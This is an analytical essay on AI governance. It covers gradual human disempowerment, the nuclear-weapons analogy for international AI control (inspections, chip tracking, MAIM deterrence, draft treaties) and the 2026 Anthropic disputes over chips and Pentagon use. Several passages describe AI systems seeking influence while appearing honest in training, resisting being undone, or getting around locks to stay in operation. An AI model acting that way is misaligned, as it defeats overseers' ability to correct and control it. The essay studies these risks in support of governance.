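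They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what happens. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways thriving but who have little influence over the states they live in. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs, for example because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

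Of the six features, this argument relies most on the absence of human staff. Speed and copyability make the change quicker, and the argument does not need unchosen aims. The absence of human staff is also where the comparison with capitalism fails. Every capitalist economy to date has run on human labor, so the good record of market economies comes entirely from a period when firms needed people.

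### Would ownership, votes and laws be enough?

People could lose their jobs and still own the companies. Suppose that the AI running one of the firms in Critch's production web faithfully serves its shareholders. The firm can still automate everything, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as any of them. Competition alone does not explain why it would use its resources in a way that deprives those shareholders of oxygen. Critch's ending therefore requires another cause, such as firms with the wrong aims, or damage that every firm causes and no owner can prevent alone, like the waste in the lake. His story includes firms with the wrong aims, since the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training.

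Owners might also lose control of what they own. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. Kulveit and his co-authors cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital does not preserve power in periods of rapid growth. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. That example supports a prediction of relative disempowerment better than one of absolute disempowerment, because the aristocrats mostly did not starve. Ownership would also do little for the billions of people who own no shares.

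*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* because all its feedback loops make matters worse. In that paper's scenario, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but voters could intervene, and people have organized, protested and fought over new technologies in the past. People also act on what they expect to happen. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives.

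This is a fair criticism, and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement is evidence for it. But its signatories were responding to the same competitive pressure that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. Their paper does consider whether people would notice and resist, and answers that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička's alternative is not especially comforting either, since it could include major social conflict.

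Laws work only while someone can enforce them. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had already handed its work to 100 billion AI employees. By then "the ship has sailed", he said, because people would have no other way to get the work done and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. Governments in Critch's story likewise find that they cannot shut down the production web without a civil war. A law would have to come well before either point, and the time available depends partly on how fast the economy grows.

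### Fifty years or nine

Suppose that a country keeps people in charge of important decisions and that this costs it a tenth of its growth rate. Its neighbor has no such rule and grows at 10% a year, so the careful country grows at 9%. If they start out equal, then after 50 years the neighbor's economy is larger by a factor of

(1.10 / 1.09)⁵⁰ ≈ 1.6

Now suppose that AI speeds everything up, so that the neighbor grows at 100% a year and the careful country at 90%. The same gap opens in about nine years:

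(2.00 / 1.90)⁹ ≈ 1.6

Fifty years includes a dozen US presidential elections, while nine years includes only two or three. The calculation also applies to two industries in one country, such as one where people approve every contract and one where they don't.

Faster growth alone does not shorten the time. If keeping people in charge reduced growth by one percentage point in both cases, the fast economies would grow at 100% and 99%, and the gap would take about 91 years to open. The result depends on human control reducing growth by more when growth is faster. That seems likely, because a person who needs a day to approve a plan holds back a fast machine much more than a slow one.

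After nine years of 90% growth, the careful country's economy would be more than 320 times its original size. Many countries today live safely beside neighbors with economies far more than 1.6 times as large as their own. The danger is that the gap keeps widening. In the fast case, the neighbor's economy would be four times as large after 27 years. A government that expects this and does not trust its neighbor has a reason to drop the rule long before then.

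### Policies and the failures they miss

| Policy | What it would help with | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | A few companies control services that everyone needs | A race between many smaller developers |
| Public ownership | Shareholders keep most of the gains | Rivalry between states |
| Taxes and labor law | People lose income and bargaining power | A state that no longer needs its citizens |
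| Coordinated limits on AI | Developers and countries drop safeguards to keep up | Projects that stay secret or refuse to join |

Antitrust is the policy that follows most directly from Chiang's 2017 essay. He complains that the big technology companies escape scrutiny because they don't raise prices for consumers. The same legal gap appears in Critch's story, where the automated firms sell goods so cheaply that nobody can build a case against them. A legal test that covered more than consumer prices would help in both situations. But breaking up AI companies could make it harder for developers to slow down together. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise to pause, the chance that all of them keep it is 73% with three developers and 39% with nine.

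People who blame capitalism itself may want public ownership, although Chiang asks only that companies rethink how they practice capitalism. A state-owned AI company could share its profits and ignore its stock price, but it would still need to measure its results. Soviet whaling fleets had no shareholders, but they had targets for the size of their catch, and in the mid-twentieth century they killed huge numbers of whales that the country had little use for. A state-owned AI company would also have foreign rivals, and its government might be even less willing than a private company to fall behind.

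Taxes and labor law deal with lost income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models gradual disempowerment as a chain in which AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of managing the risk is meeting people's needs after AI has spread. A basic income would let people afford to live without those jobs. Kulveit and his co-authors recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to pay people to stay involved in important sectors, but they also worry that redistribution would give the state economic power over citizens, who would live on its payments instead of funding it. The tax would solve the economic problem by making people depend more on a government that has less reason to listen to them.

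None of these three policies would prevent misalignment, and the second half of *What failure looks like* explains why. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would score well in training, because a good score leads people to use it. It would also have a reason to seem honest if trainers rewarded that. Christiano does not know how often training will produce such systems. His argument does not depend on profit, so it applies equally to a charity or a defense ministry.

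Coordinated limits fit the argument about competition most closely, since they would work like a rule that every farm must use a filter. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. Limits on training could also reduce the danger from misalignment by giving researchers more time, though a model that stayed within the limits might still be misaligned. Kulveit and his co-authors expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable the forbidden uses are, the more people will try to get around the rules. If only some countries adopted the limits, the strongest economies could end up where people have the least influence. The limits would therefore have to bind rival states, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying.

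## Nuclear weapons as a model for international control

Rival states have agreed to limit a dangerous technology and checked each other's compliance before, most famously with nuclear weapons. Some of the people building AI want to do the same with AI. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the machine learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the creation of the atomic bomb".

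A week earlier, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had written in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA". The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would oversee every project above some threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and then individual countries would require it. Projects below the threshold would need no license or audit.

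In June 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favor an AI agency "inspired by what the International Atomic Energy Agency is today", VOA reported. He acknowledged, in remarks carried by SBS, that only the member states could create one.

### The size of a danger and its mechanism

The people who signed the 2023 statement thought AI could do harm on the scale of a nuclear war and that governments should take it as seriously, but they made no claim about how the harm would come about. Dangers of similar size can need different responses. An asteroid could also kill as many people as a nuclear war, but it couldn't be deterred. Pandemics and nuclear war, the two dangers the statement lists alongside AI, also need different responses, because vaccines can't protect people from nuclear weapons.

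An international AI agency modeled on the atomic one can work only if dangerous AI, like a bomb, requires something that inspectors can find and count, and if governments let the inspectors in.

The IAEA's record makes it an attractive model for AI governance. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues against copying the agency but still calls its inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s. Inspectors have caught several countries breaking the rules and have helped to reverse the violations, except in North Korea.

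But this record comes from inspecting countries that do not have nuclear weapons. The agency checks that a Japanese or Brazilian reactor is not supplying a secret bomb program, but it does not count American or Russian warheads. OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold near the frontier, which would instead apply first to the most advanced projects in the most powerful countries. Arms control between the superpowers is a closer precedent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Both governments already had the weapons and had concluded that they could manage with fewer.

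### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz reviewed scholarly work that uses the nuclear analogy. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to AI weapons. This left 43 works for the review.

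Papers that compare AI with nuclear technology deal with four problems. Some examine how people first tried to govern a transformative technology in the 1930s and 1940s. Others cover rivalry between states, and a third group covers international institutions and agreements. The most recent group covers safety rules within a country, such as the licensing of nuclear power plants and the laws on who pays after an accident.

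The similarities these scholars mention are mostly broad. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could cause a global catastrophe. The differences are more specific. AI is software, it changes faster, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it hard to monitor. There is also much less agreement about the danger of AI than there was about the danger of the bomb after Hiroshima.

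Hatz mainly finds that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely alike. It offers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry precisely, and it also offers warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work she reviews, found that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that a leading AI developer should not put off safety work until the last moment, because even security as tight as at Los Alamos would leave its rivals close behind. Nuclear history also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. If governments once seriously considered giving the most dangerous nuclear work to an international body, a similar idea for AI is harder to dismiss as fantasy.

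This is convincing, but its standard for usefulness is low. Hatz counts learning that a nuclear policy is wrong for AI as a useful lesson, and by that standard nearly any comparison is useful if examined carefully. Her selection rules also favored people who had found the comparison worth pursuing. She accepts that AI and nuclear weapons would have to be much more alike to justify copying a policy directly, which is what the critics object to.

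Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons against using non-proliferation as a model for AI governance. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, as electricity does, while the most important use of splitting atoms is a weapon. Second, AI becomes more valuable by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. Third, AI has no input that, like plutonium, its owners can keep from others. They describe nuclear non-proliferation as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them.

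Whether the third reason holds depends on the threat model. If an army wants AI to plan deliveries or sort satellite photographs, a slightly worse model is only slightly less useful, and one that anybody can download may be good enough, so a cartel would achieve little. But if the worry is superintelligence, the first superintelligent system could matter as much as the first nuclear bomb. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this is possible, though they consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea.

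They also raise a problem that Hatz's finding does not resolve. Diplomats who spend time on an AI agency modeled on the atomic energy agency have less time to work on standards for aircraft software or medical devices. Describing a problem as "proliferation" may also lead people to look for a cartel to solve it.

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) favors limiting what states do with AI over limiting who has it. One of its models is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other of dangerous naval maneuvers but did not have to give up any ships. States could similarly announce large training runs or report dangerous accidents. Such promises would be easier to negotiate than a ban and would reduce misunderstandings, but they would not make the training runs themselves safer.

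### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international body would control the raw materials for atomic energy and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

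Hatz reports two explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasize that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps gave them reason to think so. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the Soviet Union would have admitted foreign inspectors and held back its own program, while the United States would still have had its bombs. Even if everyone had complied, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build a bomb.

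A limit on training compute would be somewhat fairer, because countries below the limit could still reach it. But the leader would keep its existing models, chips and experienced staff, so a rival that expected the agreement to fail would have the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded under different conditions. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, thought as many as eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973. The superpowers tacitly cooperated to prevent this, and serious negotiations began in 1965. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. By then neither could hope to keep a monopoly, and both could gain by stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

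The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all tested bombs in between. This timing counts against the common story that the horror of Hiroshima persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence* also calls that story too simple. The story suggests that international control of AI will require a similar disaster. A disaster might make governments more willing to talk about AI, but they would still need terms that suit both leading powers.

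### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

A treaty also needs something to inspect. For AI the usual candidate is the chip, which is why Anthropic's Dario Amodei could compare selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, work through the comparison in detail. They match training to the enrichment of uranium, the process that makes it usable in a bomb:

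| Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|
| Enriching uranium | Training a model |
| A centrifuge | A chip |
| An enrichment plant | A data center |
| Uranium going into the plant | Training data |
| Enriched uranium | A trained model |

Some proposals for international control of AI draw mainly on the way inspectors account for nuclear material. Inspectors track uranium from the mine through the enrichment plant to the reactor, using serial numbers, remote monitoring and visits. This lets them estimate a country's *breakout time*, the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Governments could track AI chips in the same way, from the factory to the data center.

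Chips should be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item on the international control list for nuclear exports. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needs. But they expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and smugglers have already brought large numbers of controlled chips into China.

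AI chips are easier to smuggle than uranium because they are not radioactive. A detector at a port can pick up uranium inside a container, but a crate of AI chips looks like any other electronics. Sastry and colleagues consider this a real limit on the comparison, along with a more serious one: nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the release of model weights. Plans for a bomb have leaked before, but anyone who has them still needs the uranium. Someone who obtains a model's weights can skip training, the step that takes the most compute.

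Suppose thieves steal 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, about enough for two bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. If they divide it equally among 100 buyers, no buyer has enough for a bomb, and the plant's next inventory will come up 50 kilograms short. If they instead copy a model's weights and sell the file to 100 buyers, every buyer has the whole model. An inventory shows nothing missing because the developer still has it too. Control of chips would still limit how many copies each buyer could run, though a single rack can run thousands.

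The other weakness is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years from now | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 |
| 4 | 1,200 |

The requirement has fallen a hundredfold after

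ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Inspectors can use satellite photographs to find a building that holds 100,000 chips. A little over four years later, the same computing job would need only 1,000 chips, which fit into 14 racks in one room of an ordinary data center.

The actual decline may be faster. Epoch AI estimates that cost falls 13-fold per year, at which rate a hundredfold drop takes ln 100 / ln 13 ≈ 1.8 years. But cheaper chips also lower cost, so the compute needed for training is probably falling more slowly than this.

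A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, most of them doing harmless work. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on compute may affect when people gain an AI capability, and who gains it first, more than whether they gain it. Horowitz and Kahn similarly think export controls gain a limited amount of time. The two groups disagree mostly about how valuable that time is. Four extra years would be very valuable if researchers could use them to learn how to train safe systems.

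### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that cannot agree on inspections might still deter each other. Under *mutual assured destruction*, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither had a reason to attack first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose an AI version, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their reasoning goes like this:

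1. A state with the only superintelligence could dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger them all.
2. Rivals therefore cannot afford to let any state finish building one.
3. They watch each other's projects and sabotage any that get too close.
4. Every state expects this, so none makes a serious attempt.

Sabotage could begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors also recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

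For deterrence to work, each side must be able to see when a rival is about to cross a *red line*, the point that triggers an attack. Hendrycks has suggested, as the red line, a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He expects that such a project would take months to produce a superintelligence, long enough for rivals to detect and disrupt it.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI argues that the red line is hard to see because developers approach it gradually. The share of Anthropic's code written by Claude, for example, has risen past 90% without any obvious point for a foreign government to attack. Developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies are unlikely to do better.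 Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to allow inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

The other requirement is that sabotage stops the project, and MIRI doubts that it would. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model if someone tampers with its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. That delay could be useful if they spent it on safety, but it would not deter a government that expected either to dominate the world or to be dominated.

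Spies can also raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. If China bought large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, Arnold (2025) writes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the United States could mistake the purchase for a push toward superintelligence. Spies watching chips and data centers could also miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals. Arnold adds that progress could come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, that development may be spread across many laboratories, and that the spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent who can observe a project can also steal from it.

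Small error rates add up over time. Suppose each side assesses the other every month and has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the red line is close. Over five years, the two sides make 120 assessments, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.70

False alarms happened in the Cold War too, as when the satellite system Stanislav Petrov was monitoring reported five missiles. But a nuclear power with submarines can wait to see whether the missiles land, because its submarines will survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to act. It therefore has more reason to attack on weak evidence, although destroying a data center would do far less harm than firing nuclear missiles.

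*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that attacks on data centers could escalate to nuclear war, and that deterrence fails if any important decision-maker has not heard of it or does not believe in it. Better hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. A long standoff could also increase the risk of misalignment, because each state would want AI systems that strongly favored its own side.

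Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone recommends them, so they want states to adopt measures that make the situation more stable. They may well be right about what governments would do. If so, MAIM is a good forecast of a dangerous confrontation, and the objections are reasons to expect that confrontation to go badly. MIRI accepts the forecast but wants a red line that is much easier to see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. States would then deter each other from getting near superintelligence at all, and would give up some of the benefits of AI to do so.

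### What a bomb lacks

Nuclear powers worry about who might use their weapons, so the United States developed *permissive action links*, locks that keep a warhead from going off without the right code. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants to find an equivalent for AI. This is a sensible hope for preventing misuse, since a model could refuse dangerous requests from anyone without special permission. A misaligned system is a harder problem because, unlike a warhead, it could have aims of its own. An AI agent with the goal of staying in operation, for example, might look for a way around the lock. Even if two governments kept every promise in a treaty, one of them could still lose control of a system that the treaty allowed.

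Nuclear weapons also have no commercial use, and there is a fairly clear line between them and civilian nuclear energy. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while bomb makers prefer about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, because a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They count 51 notable machine learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. Armies now buy the same models as banks, which led Anthropic and the Pentagon to argue over the terms of use. A ban on nuclear weapons tests did not take a product away from anyone's customers, but a limit on AI would affect businesses in every industry, and many of them would lobby against it.

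Finally, AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so each generation can shorten the wait for the next. Nuclear weapons did not help physicists design better ones, and the United States took seven years to get from the first atomic bomb to the first hydrogen bomb. Faster progress leaves less time for diplomacy, and the main negotiations for the Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 27-fold during talks of that length, and it will fall faster if AI speeds up the research.

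### Nuclear winter as the better comparison

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, compares AI to a nuclear winter rather than to the sudden, total explosions people usually think of. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, harvests would fail, and people would starve in countries that no missile had hit. The article argues that AI similarly disrupts systems everyone depends on, with effects that spread in ways that are hard to predict. For example, false news stories and synthetic images weaken people's trust in what they see, which damages elections. The article also warns that all-or-nothing thinking made the nuclear arms race more dangerous and could do the same with AI.

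Nuclear winter is a better analogy for some AI threat models, including gradual disempowerment. It also explains why a country with no AI industry should have a say in how others use AI. But the analogy is incomplete. Nuclear winter has a single cause, nuclear war, which governments can choose not to fight, while the slow effects of AI come from millions of separate choices by companies and users. Treaties between great powers are poorly suited to preventing those effects, but better suited to preventing a sudden disaster at a frontier laboratory. The harm already done by false news stories is no evidence that such a disaster won't happen.

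### Draft treaties in 2025 and 2026

Some recent proposals try to account for the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after the Atoms for Peace program of the 1950s. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly keep essential inputs such as chips from non-members. Sharing the benefits would partly address the problem that made the Baruch Plan fail, because a country that is behind would get something in return for staying behind.

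In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit the total compute that anyone may use to train a model, and members could change the thresholds later. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and visa bans.

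The draft would also restrict some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) explains that AI would keep advancing even if states perfectly controlled compute, because progress also comes from data and algorithms. Some research would also weaken inspections. For instance, if engineers learned to train a frontier model on small groups of chips scattered over many sites, inspectors would have no large data center to visit. The paper concentrates on how a technical body with staff from several member countries could check compliance, and leaves open exactly which research a treaty should prohibit.

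Another AI Frontiers essay, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China could prevent cheating without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would work for large companies that cooperate, but governments would have to trust the auditors with valuable secrets, and the audits would miss a hidden state laboratory.

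Banning research departs further from the nuclear model than inspecting chips does, because ideas leave almost no physical trace. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. These are good ways to uncover a secret project that employs hundreds of people, but they become less reliable as AI takes over the research and fewer people are involved. Inspectors would then have to depend on records of what the AI systems had done, and the government under inspection would probably control the machines that kept them.

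## The nuclear comparison in the 2026 disputes over chips and military use

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI chips to nuclear weapons to argue against selling them to China. Within six weeks, other people were using his comparison against him, arguing that if AI is like nuclear weapons, the US government cannot let his company decide how the military uses it.

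### Chips for China

When Amodei spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos, the United States was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processor to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* reports that the Trump administration reversed a Biden-era restriction on chip sales to China after intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. As of April 2026, Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is powerful but not its newest chip, as long as the US government received 25% of every sale. This arrangement fits neither Amodei's view nor Huang's. A government would not let a company sell North Korea nuclear weapons in return for a quarter of the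 price, and it would have no security reason to charge a special fee on ordinary goods.

Huang called the comparison "lunacy" in an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and attacked it again in May. He told a Stanford class that chips are not weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs, and that he recommends them to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

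He is right about a single chip. But a reader commented below the article that one GPU is more like 0.001% of a bomb factory, so 100,000 GPUs would equal a whole factory. That is closer to how arms control researchers compare chips to centrifuges, but it still leaves out the chips' civilian uses. A ban on selling chips to China affects Chinese hospitals as well as the Chinese army.

### What China can make or buy

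Huang's other objection is that China already has plenty of computing power. Patel asked what would happen if China used Nvidia's chips to train a model as good as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic has offered to governments for cybersecurity work. Huang answered that Anthropic trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, of a type abundant in China.

Even if this is true, it does not refute Amodei. North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006, and that is no reason to sell it more. The objection works only if extra chips would make little difference. That may be true of extra bombs, since a few may be enough to deter an invasion, but a country with enough chips to train one frontier model can use a second batch to train another, or to run twice as many copies.

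The evidence about China's chip supply is mixed. Amodei said at Davos that the United States is "many years ahead of China" in making chips, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). But Tom's Hardware cites public documents showing that Chinese universities with close ties to the arms industry acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100, an older chip. These purchases are evidence against Huang's prediction that the Chinese military will avoid American technology, as the Pentagon avoids Chinese systems. Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia would profit from chip sales to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, although Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic.

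The purchases and the smuggling of controlled chips show that China can get some chips despite export controls, but not that it has all the chips it wants. Huang said that "chips exist in China" but did not say how many, which matters more. If Chinese companies buy large numbers of H200s, that will suggest they were short of good chips.

### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

The other dispute was over Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, described its history on EconTalk (2026). In the summer of 2024, under President Biden, the department agreed to use Anthropic's model Claude for classified work. The contract barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. A year later, the Trump administration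 expanded the deal to as much as $200 million and kept both restrictions. Then a new under secretary, Emil Michael, reviewed the contract and asked that it allow "all lawful use".

Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but not these two. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons on its own, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate AI. Ball gives the example of a weather app that sells its users' locations. The government can legally buy such data, but most people were protected because no analyst had time to study their records. AI could give the government the equivalent of millions of analysts.

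On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth might declare Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, which would exclude it from military contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

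Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation that followed was narrower. According to Ball, contractors could still use Claude, but not in their work for the Pentagon. He adds that the government normally uses this designation only against companies from hostile countries.

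### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, applied Amodei's comparison to Amodei's own company in an essay called "Anthropic and Alignment". Gruber (2026) and the economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, both quote it at length. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. International law ultimately depends on power. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
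2. AI will be at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei himself suggests.
3. A company that controls such AI could rival the US military.
4. No government will tolerate a rival like that.
5. So Anthropic must let Congress and the president decide how its models are used, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson can fairly assume the second premise when he argues with Amodei, because Amodei himself writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". But Thompson also says that current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the military, so his argument is about where AI is heading and does not show that Anthropic was a rival to the state in February 2026.

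The third premise also requires one company to have something the government cannot get elsewhere, because a government with several suppliers can stop buying from one of them. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. That was not entirely true at the time, since Claude was the only language model available on classified systems, but OpenAI soon reached its own deal with the Pentagon.

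Readers disagreed about what Thompson was defending. The journalist Nilay Patel called the essay an argument for fascism. Gruber read it as an argument against rule by corporations, and complained that Congress was absent from the dispute.

### Smith's weapons and a private bomb maker

Smith thinks Thompson's argument has to prevail. He writes that a state must have a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannons. He argues that if frontier AI becomes as powerful as a nuclear weapon, a company that insists on full control of it is in effect asking to own one. Smith concludes that AI companies must either try to overthrow the state or submit to it, and recommends that they submit.

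Smith then asks why governments don't regulate AI as a weapon, whoever is using it. He imagines an angry teenager who gets around a model's safeguards and has an AI agent arrange for a laboratory to make a deadly virus. Millions of people can already use such agents without a license, and the main protection is the safeguards companies have built in. Smith accepts that society tolerates some dangerous machines, such as cars, because the economy depends on them. But he suspects the real reason for the lack of rules is that nobody has yet carried out a terrible attack with an AI agent.

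These are separate threat models, one about a company's power and the other about its customers. Giving the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude would do nothing about the teenager, while licensing rules could make the teenager's plan harder without giving the Pentagon anything. In worrying about companies, Smith also assumes that a superintelligence would obey its owner, whether a company or the government.

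Torenberg (2026) turns the argument into a thought experiment in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published on the website of the technology venture capital firm a16z. He imagines that in 1945 a private company, the McBombalds Corporation, has built the atomic bomb, and President Truman wants to buy two to end the war with Japan. The company instead offers a demonstration over an uninhabited area, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near a city. It also keeps its own bombs, and can turn off the switch on those. Torenberg says it is not obvious what Truman should do, but he thinks anyone who objects to government control of such a weapon has to explain who deserves that power instead.

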